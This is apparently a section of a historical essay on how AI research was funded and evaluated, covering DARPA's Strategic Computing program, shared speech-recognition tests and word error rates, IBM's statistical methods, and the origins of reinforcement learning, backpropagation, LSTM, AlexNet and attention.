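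Pomerleau (1990) reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a later version of ALVINN learned to drive in less than five minutes by watching a person drive. By 1991 ALVINN could drive on roads at more than 80 km/h. DARPA's 1983 plan had called for the land vehicle to reach 80 km/h on roads by 1990, so a method the planners had not chosen met the speed target about a year late. ALVINN needed only about 37,000 multiplications to process an image. The planners' estimate of the computing required was enormous partly because it assumed a particular method, though their vehicle also had to do much more than steer. A group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich reached 100 km/h on the autobahn without a neural network, using simple detectors for the edges of the road, but puddles and shadows could mislead the detectors.

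ALVINN's funding was mixed. Pomerleau credited three contracts from the Office of Naval Research, a grant from NSF and two DARPA contracts, one of them a Strategic Computing contract called "Road Following". DARPA chose the problem, and the researchers chose to use a neural network. According to Roland and Shiman, Strategic Computing discounted neural networks as a technology. Back-propagation, the fundamental discovery that ALVINN applied, already existed, so Strategic Computing can take some credit only for an excellent early test of it.

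### What else the program delivered

Battle management came closest to what Cooper had promised. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, developers set up a test room that received the same information as the command center, and naval officers tried out each new version. By 1987 one expert system could do in 90 minutes work that took the staff 15 hours. The Navy used it routinely to monitor whether its ships were ready for duty. This project is good evidence for building a system alongside its users. It is weaker evidence for Cooper's theory of pull, because expert systems were already fairly good at this kind of planning and the Navy did not have to wait for a breakthrough.

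DARPA canceled the pilot's associate before it was complete, though some parts proved useful. DART, a program for planning military transport that joined Strategic Computing later, did better. Roland and Shiman repeat one account that it was valuable enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI, but they give no figures.

Results lower down the pyramid also departed from the plan. Kahn had hoped for general-purpose expert systems that would work on any subject once someone supplied the knowledge. Two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, tried to combine the best techniques in one package and failed. Computer vision also fell well short of its goals, but speech recognition, for which DARPA was introducing shared tests, met or exceeded its own.

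The most visible success was in parallel computing. The second version of the Connection Machine had about 65,000 simple processors and could carry out billions of calculations a second. DARPA placed at least 16 of these machines with researchers, but they were very hard to program for most purposes, and their maker eventually stopped building computers. DARPA also supported MOSIS, a service through which university researchers and students could get their own chip designs manufactured.

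DARPA's opinion of Strategic Computing depended on who was in charge. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the computing office in 1987 and thought that AI was not ready for a big push. He compared the program to a swimmer fighting the current and said that DARPA should behave more like a surfer and wait for a wave. When Carnegie Mellon's researchers showed him three years of measured progress in speech, language and driving, he told them he saw no new ideas. Novelty was a reasonable test if the purpose was discovery, but an odd one for a program that Congress had funded for its applications. Between 1987 and 1989 the office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million to less than $31 million, although Schwartz started a small program on neural networks.

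DARPA never published a final assessment of Strategic Computing. It moved the money toward high-performance computing and gradually stopped mentioning machine intelligence. Congress did not ask for an explanation, even after its auditors noticed the change in 1993. Roland and Shiman call the program a failure by its own standard because it never combined its parts into an intelligent machine, but they think it probably spent its money "as effectively as any government research program". This is an informed opinion, since they made no systematic comparison with other programs.

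### The cost of choosing early

The three governments committed themselves to different degrees:

| Program | What it fixed at the start | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Logic programming, and parallel machines designed to run it | How to build the machines and write their software |
| Strategic Computing | Three applications with dates, and a reliance on expert systems and parallel computers | Which parallel designs and vision methods to use |
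| Alvey | Four fields, including knowledge-based systems | Which projects, languages and machines to support |

The choices behind these programs were sensible in 1982. Expert systems were starting to sell, logic programming was elegant and promising, and few researchers worked on neural networks. Ten years later, companies had lost much of their enthusiasm for expert systems, cheap general-purpose workstations had replaced many specialized AI computers, and more researchers were using statistical methods and neural networks.

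Japan had the most to lose from these changes because the parts of its project depended on one another. Anyone who did not want to program in logic had little reason to want a machine built for it. In Britain, the work on chips and software engineering could be useful whatever happened to knowledge-based systems. DARPA had also relied on expert systems, and it bought researchers special computers for the LISP language just as the field was turning to workstations. But it spread its risk in parallel computing. Stephen Squires, who ran that part of the program, gave small sums to many rival designs and larger sums only to those that worked and could be scaled up, so he still had others when one failed.

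DARPA also changed course more easily. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing, and they blame turnover among its leaders for much of the program's incoherence. The turnover also made it easier to abandon bad ideas, since new directors had little reason to defend their predecessors' plans. But it put good work at risk too, including Carnegie Mellon's speech research under Schwartz.

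## Shared tests and measured progress in speech and language, from 1985

The speech teams of the 1970s had taken such different tests that nobody could say how much better Harpy was than its rivals. After DARPA began funding speech research on a large scale again in 1984, the agency and the researchers agreed on the tests in detail, according to the National Research Council. The result was the common task method, which has four parts:

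1. Every team gets the same training data, such as recorded sentences with correct transcripts.
2. An organization that isn't competing holds back a test set until the teams have finished their systems.
3. A computer program scores the results by a rule that the teams know in advance.
4. The teams meet regularly to compare scores and explain how their systems work.

A funder using this method has to define the problem precisely but doesn't have to choose a solution. A team could write rules of grammar, collect statistics or try something new, and the scoring program would score every approach the same way. The meetings let the losing teams find out what the winners had done and copy it.

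### Pierce's complaint

The method addressed a complaint that John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had made in 1969. He thought speech recognition attracted money in the same way as schemes for extracting gold from the sea. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, quotes the letter in which Pierce compared the typical researcher to a mad inventor or an untrustworthy engineer. Pierce wrote that such people built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and he called the work "an experience, not an experiment" because nobody learned anything definite from it.

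His letter implied that engineers should stop trying to build general speech recognizers until scientists understood speech and language better. This applied the linear model of innovation to one field. Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report on machine translation. Most American companies and universities left the field or kept to small problems, such as recognizing isolated words from one speaker. But ARPA began its own speech program two years later.

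Pierce was better at identifying the field's problem than at proposing a solution. Researchers could turn their work into experiments by measuring it properly, without waiting for a theory of language.

### Statistics at IBM

Fred Jelinek, a specialist in information theory at Cornell, went to IBM for the summer of 1972 and stayed for two decades. According to Jelinek (2009), *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, IBM became interested in speech because it worried that computers would soon be fast enough for everything its customers wanted, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would need a great deal of computing. Jelinek's group chose its own method for working on the problem IBM had set.

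The group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel, an idea from Claude Shannon's work on communication. The speaker has a string of words W in mind, but the machine receives only the sound A. Its best guess is the W that gives the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that those words would produce that sound. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say those words. For example, "the mail is late" and "the male is late" sound the same, so the acoustic model gives them the same probability. The language model gives "the mail is late" a higher probability because people say "mail" more often in that position.

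IBM estimated both from data. For the language model, it counted three-word sequences in text. To estimate how likely "late" is after "mail is", the program divided the count of "mail is late" by the count of "mail is". Many sensible sequences never appeared in the text, and giving them a probability of zero would guarantee a mistake whenever somebody said one. The group therefore used a weighted average of the three-word, two-word and single-word frequencies.

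IBM's researchers also had a target. Around 1978 they set out to recognize sentences from the company's correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and promised their managers that a system would do this in nearly real time by 1984. They kept the promise, but speakers had to pause between words and the system had to learn each person's voice.

They tested each change on fixed material with an automatic score. Liberman calls this a "nearly glamour- and deceit-proof" way out of the trap Pierce had described. They also invented perplexity, a measure of how hard a task was. A perplexity of 60 means that, at each point, the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words. Jelinek thought ARPA's earlier measure, the average number of words a grammar allowed, was simply false.

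### DARPA's first tests

Charles Wayne, who started a new speech program at DARPA in 1986, adopted IBM's way of comparing methods and used it to compare research groups as well. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, says that no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time. That is too strong for AI in general, since DARPA was then funding the autonomous land vehicle, which had demonstrations rather than shared tests. But speech researchers had to overcome Pierce's criticisms. Many of them disliked the arrangement and complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

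The first task, Resource Management, used questions that a naval officer might ask a database of ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The National Bureau of Standards (later NIST) chose the test sentences and wrote the scoring software. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* describes how the bureau ran the tests. BBN and Carnegie Mellon took the first tests in the spring of 1987. By June 1988 the test had 300 sentences from 12 speakers, and systems meant to work with any voice had a standard training set from 72 other people.

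In June 1988 every team had to use the same grammar, with a perplexity of about 60, and also report its results without a grammar. This closed the gap in ARPA's 1971 specification, which had allowed a team to reduce its errors by using a grammar that permitted fewer sentences. The bureau also had to settle many small matters, such as how to count "San Diego", which BBN's system treated as two words and the official word list treated as one.

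### Counting the errors

The main score was the word error rate. A program lines up the recognizer's output with a correct transcript, called the reference, and counts three kinds of error. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. If the reference has N words, then

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / N.

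Suppose someone asks, "How many ships were in Galveston May third?" and the recognizer produces "Many ships are in Galveston on May third":

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference** | how | many | ships | were | in | Galveston | | May | third |
| **Output** | | many | ships | are | in | Galveston | on | May | third |
| **Error** | deletion | | | substitution | | | insertion | | |

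The reference has eight words, so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The recognizer got six of the eight words right, but a score of 75% correct would not count the extra "on" as an error.

Insertions can push the word error rate above 100%. Pallett gives figures typical of the October 1987 tests. The best results with a grammar had about 2.5% substitutions, 1.5% deletions and 2.5% insertions, for a total of 6.5%. The worst results without a grammar had 78% substitutions, 1.5% deletions and 75% insertions, for a total of about 155%.

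The scoring program was least accurate for bad recognizers. It looked for the best match between output and reference, so it sometimes paired words that matched only by chance. A researcher named Hunt simulated a recognizer that was wrong most of the time and deleted 26.9% of the words, but the program reported deletions of 0.16%. The distortion was negligible for good recognizers.

A more basic weakness is that every error counts the same. Leaving out "how" hardly matters in the example, but hearing "Houston" for "Galveston" would send the officer information about the wrong port. ARPA's program in the 1970s had counted errors in meaning, which are closer to what a user cares about, but counting word errors was much easier to automate and left less to argue about.

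### How error rates fell

DARPA's tests moved to harder kinds of speech over the years. After Resource Management, DARPA used questions about air travel, and Marcus (1992) reports the best result on them in an overview of that year's DARPA workshop. Later tests used broadcast news and telephone conversations. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) covers broadcast news, and ISIP, a university speech group, lists the telephone results from the fall of 1997.

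| Speech | Date | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about ships, read aloud | October 1987 | About 6.5% |
| Questions about air travel | 1992 | About 6% |
| Broadcast news | 1997 | 16.2% |
| Broadcast news | 1998 | 13.5% |
| Telephone conversations | Fall 1997 | 35.1% |

Recognizers were getting better even though the error rates in the table mostly go up, because the tests were getting harder. People reading prepared questions speak clearly and use a limited vocabulary, while people talking on the telephone interrupt themselves, restart sentences and talk about anything.

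Marcus seems to have exaggerated when he reported that error rates on DARPA's tests had fallen by a factor of two to three every year for five years. Even halving every year would have cut the October 1987 rate of 6.5% to 0.2% by 1992, but SRI's recognizer still had an error rate of 4.8% on the ship questions in February 1991. Errors on broadcast news fell by about a sixth between 1997 and 1998, which was more typical of later progress.

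More data also helped. On one set of telephone conversations, the best system in 2003 had an error rate of 20.4%. A year later IBM reached 16.1% on the same recordings, using better techniques and about ten times as much training speech.

In the 1990s, people still recognized speech far more accurately than machines did. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared the best published machine results with those of human listeners. The best machine got 0.72% of spoken digit strings wrong, while people got 0.009% wrong. For spoken letters of the alphabet, the machine error rate was 5% and the human rate was 1.6%, even though people had the harder task of recognizing letters run together.

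### Retrieval, extraction and translation

DARPA extended the method to finding documents, extracting facts from text, summarizing and translating, each of which needed its own score. For extraction, a program can calculate the share of a text's facts that a system found and the share of its answers that were right. For retrieval, people first have to judge which documents are relevant. Translation is harder to score because a sentence has many good translations. In 2002 IBM researchers proposed BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a machine's translation shares with human translations, and it became the standard score.

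NIST lists a series of extraction tests that began in 1999 and a series of translation tests that began in 2001. In *Multilingual Topic Detection and Tracking*, Wayne (2000) credits shared data and testing with "enormous progress" in finding news stories on the same topic, even as the tasks became harder. He had promoted the method for years, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

Shared tests required collections of speech and text that no single laboratory wanted to pay for. In 1987 Jelinek went to see Jacob Schwartz, the head of DARPA's computing office, and explained what American researchers needed. Schwartz was unenthusiastic about much of the AI research he had inherited, but he immediately asked Wayne to organize the work. The collection went to the University of Pennsylvania rather than IBM, because owners of text would charge a rich company too much. The Linguistic Data Consortium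 opened at the university in 1992 and began distributing data to researchers.

Liberman thinks the method helped DARPA's managers most by giving them proof of gradual progress. They could use this proof to defend steady funding for decades, even when nobody had yet built a product that many people wanted. The land vehicle's managers had no comparable proof of progress.

### Did the tests produce new ideas?

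Researchers mostly used the tests to choose among existing ideas. James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Jelinek's group at IBM had applied hidden Markov models to speech in the 1970s, long before Wayne's program. IBM also developed several refinements that later became standard. One was to model each sound differently depending on the sounds before and after it. With about 50 basic sounds, that makes 125,000 combinations, far too many to learn separately, so IBM used a program to group similar ones.

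Liberman says that the method allowed many small improvements to accumulate until speech recognition and translation were useful, "without any major breakthroughs". His description is convincing because he admires the method and so has reason to credit it with breakthroughs.

IBM's work on translation is the clearest case of an important idea that began with the researchers. In the mid-1980s Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer used their after-lunch walks to discuss what else their methods might work on. They came up with translation and the stock market. They started on translation in 1987, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both French and English. The formula was the same as for speech. Given a French sentence F, the machine looks for the English sentence E with the highest value of

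P(F | E) × P(E).

It treats the French as if it were English that had passed through a noisy channel. The group chose English as the target language so its members could judge the results, and several took a two-week course in French.

In 1988 a reviewer for COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics, rejected the team's first results in statistical translation. The reviewer said that researchers had recognized the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". Statistical translation nevertheless became the dominant approach for many years. The work was curiosity-driven in the sense that the researchers chose the question, although a company paid for it. The episode is also evidence against relying on expert reviewers alone, because with a shared test the reviewer would have had to compare the system with others before dismissing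 it.

Both of IBM's applications of the noisy channel were fundamental discoveries in the sense used here. The group also gave the language model its name, and today's large language models still learn by predicting words from their context, though they use neural networks instead of counts. DARPA did not fund the main early work, but its tests helped persuade other researchers to use statistical methods. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that very few papers at the field's main conferences were statistical in 1990, but nearly all were ten years later.

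DARPA's choice of format helped the statistical side. A thousand transcribed sentences are useful to a linguist who writes rules, but they are much more useful to a program that learns from examples and can adjust itself repeatedly to improve a score. The format therefore left researchers free to choose their approach, but made statistical approaches much easier to pursue. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) likewise credit the common task method with helping to move AI from symbolic methods toward machine learning.

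Groups from AT&T, Cambridge University and France took part in the yearly tests alongside DARPA's contractors. The National Research Council found that the tests spread successful techniques very quickly, but thought they might also have narrowed the range of approaches. Copying the winner is a good way for every group to improve its system by the next meeting, but it does little to show whether a completely different system would eventually do better.

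A test can also reveal a large advance. Since 1994 biologists have held regular contests to predict the shapes of proteins. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for systems that did far better than all earlier methods. Their idea didn't come from the contest, but the results left little doubt about how good it was.

### What researchers remember

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. The oldest remembered a small field that relied on "patient money" from DARPA, which came without deliverables or even a statement of work. Researchers presented small demonstrations, and usually counted one as a success if no machine had done such a thing before. They all knew each other, so they could judge each other's work without scores.

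Several researchers dated the change to the 1990s and early 2000s, when the field grew and statistical methods became dominant. One blamed Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, and summed up his policy as "show me the metrics". This researcher said earlier grants had paid for crazy ideas that might lead to a breakthrough.

These memories are useful but selective. Wayne's groups were taking regular tests 14 years before Tether became director, and some of the others interviewed did name Wayne. Heilmeier had demanded practical results from the AI laboratories in 1975. Funders were patient at some times and with some people, and those who never received any funding are less likely to have stayed in the field long enough to be interviewed.

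Some of the researchers complained that ideas lost support if they did not score well immediately. Their main example was neural networks, which they said had languished until 2011 for this reason. Low scores can't be the whole explanation, because Lippmann found that the best published recognizer for isolated letters in the 1990s was a neural network. Church and Liberman argue that the growing emphasis on shared tests was good for neural networks, because researchers previously had no way to check whether the networks were a good idea.

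Many other interviewees welcomed the change. One said comparing results had "really brought people together to exchange ideas". Others thought scores had helped the field give up methods that people liked for their elegance but that did not work very well. This argument is strong because, without scores, the reviewer who rejected IBM's translation paper could rely on taste.

The two groups disagree mainly about how much time an idea should get to prove itself. Jelinek's group worked at IBM for about 15 years before DARPA's first test, and its early systems could handle only artificial sentences. If all funding for speech research in 1972 had come with a yearly test against systems full of handwritten rules, the statistical approach might have looked like a failure for some time. Shared tests work best when another funder supports ideas that aren't ready to be tested.

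Nearly everyone interviewed thought the current tests were inadequate, though many still considered them necessary. One said the immediate goal of a typical paper was "to get another 2%". Researchers spent about 20 years improving programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, whereas newer tests might last only a few years or even months. Church complains in his article with Liberman that the research literature is becoming "a giant leaderboard" with better numbers and less insight. A leaderboard ranks systems publicly by score. It uses the data and scoring of Wayne's method, but nobody has to come to a meeting and explain why a system worked.

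### What a score can show

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare benchmarks, as researchers now call such tests, to intelligence tests. A score directly measures only how a system did on particular examples. To conclude that it will do about as well on new examples of the same kind, a researcher needs to know that:

- nobody used the test data in building the system;
- the examples are independent samples from the same source as the new ones;
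- there are enough of them.

Researchers can sometimes relax these conditions, but DARPA's early tests had weaknesses on all three. For the October 1987 test of systems trained on each speaker's voice, the bureau deliberately reused 40 sentences from the previous test, most or all of which had been difficult for BBN's system. It also took sentences in the order speakers had recorded them, although speakers tended to read carefully at first and more casually later. Even the larger test of June 1988 had only 12 speakers, eight of whom had been in earlier tests. Pallett openly acknowledged the first two problems, and the bureau held back some recordings for future tests.

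A high score on a test doesn't by itself show progress on the wider problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine this inference for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, where a researcher must also show that success carries over to other pictures. In speech, Lippmann's comparison shows that recognizers built for one collection of recordings generally did worse on others, because their makers had carefully tuned them to its vocabulary, grammar and sound quality. A company choosing a recognizer for its telephone line would therefore have learned little from tests on newspaper sentences read in a quiet room.

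Low scores can also mislead. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every method did badly. Some concluded that such outcomes might be impossible to predict. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the sample may have been too small, or that the data may have left out something important. A funder who drops an approach after a bad result in this year's test takes a similar risk, since the approach may only need more data or a faster computer.

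## Who paid for neural networks and reinforcement learning, 1977 to 2014

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and companies train them partly by reinforcement learning. Many AI researchers dismissed one approach or the other for long periods between the late 1970s and 2012, but both still received funding. Authors usually thank their funders in their papers, so the funders are fairly easy to identify. It is harder to find out who chose the research question, because authors use much the same words to acknowledge an open-ended grant as a contract to solve a set problem.

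### Reinforcement learning and an Air Force scientist's theory

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, but nobody tells it what it should have done. A program that learns chess only from the results of its games, for example, has to work out which moves were mistakes.

Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed the modern form of reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, on a project that the Air Force Office of Scientific Research began funding in 1977. The project was meant to examine a theory by Harry Klopf, a scientist at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, according to Barto (2025), *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*. Klopf thought that living things, and even single neurons, try to get as much pleasure as possible, whereas biologists commonly thought that living things mainly try to keep their internal conditions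 stable. He persuaded the Air Force to pay for the project, according to *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview with Barto and Sutton in Communications of the ACM. Sutton had come across Klopf's work in the library at Stanford, written to him and gone to Massachusetts on his advice.

The professors in charge soon left Barto and Sutton alone. For five years Barto did not have to teach, go to conferences or even publish, and the Air Force asked only for annual reports and a final report. Barto and Sutton examined Klopf's theory and rejected parts of it, but it led them to the problem of how to learn from rewards instead of correct answers, which most machine learning researchers were neglecting.

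Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. Sutton's 1984 dissertation dealt with this through temporal difference learning, in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions. Write V(s) for the reward the system expects to collect from situation s onward. If it then receives a reward r and finds itself in situation s′, it changes its earlier estimate to

V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

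where α sets how far to move the estimate and γ, which is usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a program gives itself a 60% chance of winning a game, then moves and sees its chances fall to 40%. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, it immediately lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 58%. It does not have to wait until the game is over.

Other researchers rarely cited this work at first, but they later built on it heavily. Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning in its Go-playing programs, and companies use it to train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. The work counts as a fundamental discovery by the test used here.

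NSF paid for later stages of the research. The headline of NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* credits the agency with funding Barto's "research journey from basic science to pioneering breakthroughs", which slightly overstates its role, since the Air Force paid for the beginning. At times Barto could not get funding at all. "I wasn't going to change to what was fashionable", he said in Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025).

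Barto calls the research "purely curiosity-driven", although the original question came from Klopf, who worked for the Air Force and wanted to know whether his own theory was any good. The project was still much closer to curiosity-driven funding than to a DARPA program, because it had no application, target or deadline, and Barto and Sutton were soon pursuing questions of their own. But it started because one determined insider wanted it, which was more typical of DARPA than of NSF. Barto describes the theory as well outside mainstream science, so a panel of reviewers might easily have turned the project down.

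### Backpropagation

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron had one layer of adjustable weights, and nobody had a good way to train more. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, give a simple example of why more layers matter. A network has two inputs, and its output should be on when exactly one of them is on. This is impossible if the inputs connect directly to the output, because two inputs that each turn the output on will also turn it on together. One extra "hidden" unit between input and output solves the problem:

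| Inputs | Hidden unit (on if its total exceeds 1.5) | Total reaching the output | Output (on if its total exceeds 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | Off | 0 | Off |
| One on | Off | 1 | On |
| Both on | On | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | Off |

A person can work out these weights by hand, but not for a network with thousands of hidden units. The training examples show what the output should be, but not what any hidden unit should do.

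Backpropagation supplies that information. The network first calculates its output in the ordinary way and compares it with the correct answer. It then works backward, giving each hidden unit a share of the error:

e = s(w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ).

Here e₁ to eₙ are the errors of the units that the hidden unit feeds, w₁ to wₙ are the weights on those connections, and s is how sharply the hidden unit's output responds to a change in its input. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two units whose errors are 0.2 and −0.1, through weights of 1 and 3. The first unit should be higher and the second lower, but the second connection is stronger, so the weighted errors add up to −0.1. Training will therefore adjust the weights to make the hidden unit a little less active. One backward pass calculates the adjustments for every weight, whereas testing each weight separately would take a million trials in a network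 with a million weights.

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used backpropagation to train a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. They gave it 100 of 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts were, and it got the other four right. Its hidden units had learned to represent a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family, although none of this was explicit in the data. Almost every neural network in use today learns by some form of backpropagation.

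Both papers acknowledge support from the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation. The Navy money came from an office for research on personnel and training. The group had also received civilian support for earlier work. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* reports that in the late 1970s and early 1980s, NSF and the Navy funded projects by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland to model human thinking. According to the Golden Goose Award's *AWARDEES*, the Sloan Foundation paid for the interdisciplinary group that brought Hinton to San Diego, where Rumelhart worked.

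The System Development Foundation grew out of the System Development Corporation, one of the contractors in ARPA's speech program, and set out to give away all its money within a limited time. It made most of its grants between 1980 and 1988, according to Online Archive of California's *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records*. Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015) repeats a magazine's account of an unexpected phone call to Hinton from a foundation official, who was looking for research that "won't work or, if it does work, won't work for a long time". The story sounds embellished, but it is consistent with what the foundation funded.

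The researchers seem to have chosen the question of how a mind or a machine could form its own representations of the world. The Navy's training office presumably hoped to learn something about how people learn. If so, it got a different result, because Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that their procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

The 1986 paper notes that David Parker and Yann LeCun had each found variants of backpropagation independently. Without funding from the Navy and the foundation, researchers would probably still have had the method at about the same time, though perhaps without such a convincing demonstration of what hidden units could learn.

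### Convolutional networks at Bell Labs

LeCun joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1988. The next year he and his colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten ZIP code digits from American mail. A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, so it does not have to learn to detect the same stroke separately in each position.

Using the same weights at every position in the image greatly reduces how many numbers the network has to learn. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) reproduces the design of LeNet-5, a later version for images 32 pixels square. Its first layer has six detectors, each covering a patch of five by five pixels. Each detector needs 25 weights and a threshold, so the layer has 156 numbers to learn. Each detector is applied at 784 positions, so the layer would have 122,304 numbers to learn if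 every position needed its own weights and threshold.

AT&T funded the work by employing the researchers, and the Postal Service supplied the digits. It is less clear who chose the question. Reading digits was a practical problem with obvious customers, and by the late 1990s banks were using the networks to read checks. But LeCun had been working on how to train layered networks before AT&T hired him, and Kunihiko Fukushima had even earlier used the idea of repeating the same detectors across an image, in a model of vision that drew on brain research. This looks like what Stokes called use-inspired basic research, because the company had a use in mind and LeCun had a general method he wanted to develop.

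### Long short-term memory

Backpropagation worked poorly on long sequences, such as sentences. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some information forward at each step. Rumelhart and colleagues had pointed out that, for training, it is equivalent to a network with one layer for each step, so the error has to pass back through as many layers as there are steps. If each step halves the error, less than a millionth of it is left after 20 steps, and the network can hardly learn that a word at the start of a sentence affects one at the end.

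Sepp Hochreiter analyzed this problem in a student thesis in Munich in 1991. Six years later he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution, long short-term memory (LSTM). Their network has memory cells that keep their contents from one step to the next and change them by addition:

new contents = old contents + gate × new information.

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns to control. When the gate is 0, the cell keeps its contents unchanged, and an error can travel back through it without shrinking. By the mid-2010s, companies were using LSTM networks for speech recognition and translation.

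Hochreiter and Schmidhuber thanked the German Research Foundation for a grant. The foundation mostly funds projects that researchers propose, and the problem came from a student's thesis, so this is one of the clearest examples of curiosity-driven funding. It also shows how small such a project could be.

### Hinton's Canadian program and deep belief networks

Hinton moved from the United States to Toronto in 1987. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) quotes him as saying he moved "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship". CIFAR gets its money from governments, foundations, companies and individual donors. The fellowship helped him do research alongside his teaching. He also received grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC).

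In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. The researchers wrote the proposal and set the aims, which were to understand how the brain learns to interpret what it sees and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Early members included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov (Sandusky 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Hinton led the program for ten years. CIFAR has renewed it four times, most recently in 2025 (CIFAR, *Learning in Machines & Brains*).

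The program mainly gave scattered researchers a way to work together. In 2005 it held a week-long summer school for 28 students, and more than 2,700 people have since attended the school or its successors. The members' laboratories also had other grants. Sandusky's account does not give the program's budget, so it can't be used to compare the program's cost with that of a DARPA program.

Hinton has said that CIFAR played a key role when few people wanted to work on neural networks. The claim is plausible, though Hinton has reason to be grateful and CIFAR, which depends on donors, has reason to publicize it. Erica Fuchs argued that DARPA's managers are most useful when they bring together people who would not otherwise talk to each other. CIFAR did much the same for psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists, but the researchers ran the network themselves and nobody set them a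 technical target.

The first important result after the program began was the deep belief network, which Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published in 2006. Networks with many layers were still hard to train, so they trained one layer at a time, without using labels for the images. The first layer learned to reproduce the patterns in the images, the second learned the patterns in the first layer's activity, and so on. They then adjusted the whole network for its task. They thanked NSERC, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and two Canadian sources of equipment funding, and noted that Hinton was a CIFAR fellow.

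Deep belief networks led many researchers to think deep networks were worth another try, but the method soon fell out of use. Alspector and Dietterich observe that later researchers mostly went back to ordinary backpropagation. Deep belief networks therefore only partly pass the test of whether later work depended on them.

CIFAR's program also began too late to have produced the central ideas. When it started in 2004, backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTM were all at least seven years old. The program deserves credit mainly for keeping a small research community going and helping to train the next generation.

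### ImageNet, AlexNet and attention

In 2009, Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. They gathered pictures from the internet and paid people online to check what each one showed. The competition based on ImageNet used 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. It had most of the features of DARPA's shared tests in speech, but researchers organized it themselves. In the 2009 paper, Fei-Fei Li acknowledged research grants from Microsoft and Google, and her co-author Kai Li acknowledged an NSF grant and money from four companies. Nothing in the acknowledgments suggests that any funder had asked for a picture collection.

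In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a large convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, and the team trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet was wrong on 15.3% of the images, while the next-best entry was wrong on 26.2%.

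Almost all the ideas in AlexNet already existed. It was important because it showed how well they worked in a big enough network with enough labeled data. Within a few years, nearly all computer vision researchers had adopted deep networks. The AlexNet team worked at the University of Toronto, in the group that CIFAR and NSERC had helped Hinton build.

Attention, the last of these ideas, came from Bengio's laboratory in Montreal. In 2014, neural translation programs read a whole sentence, squeezed it into a fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that. They did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio let the program look back at every word of the original each time it chose a new one. It combines the numbers for all the words as a weighted average,

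c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ,

where each h represents a word in its context and the weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1. In translating "the black cat" into French, the program might give "cat" a weight of 0.8 when it writes "chat", and then shift most of the weight to "black" for "noir". Nobody tells it which words correspond. It learns to choose the weights by backpropagation, along with everything else.

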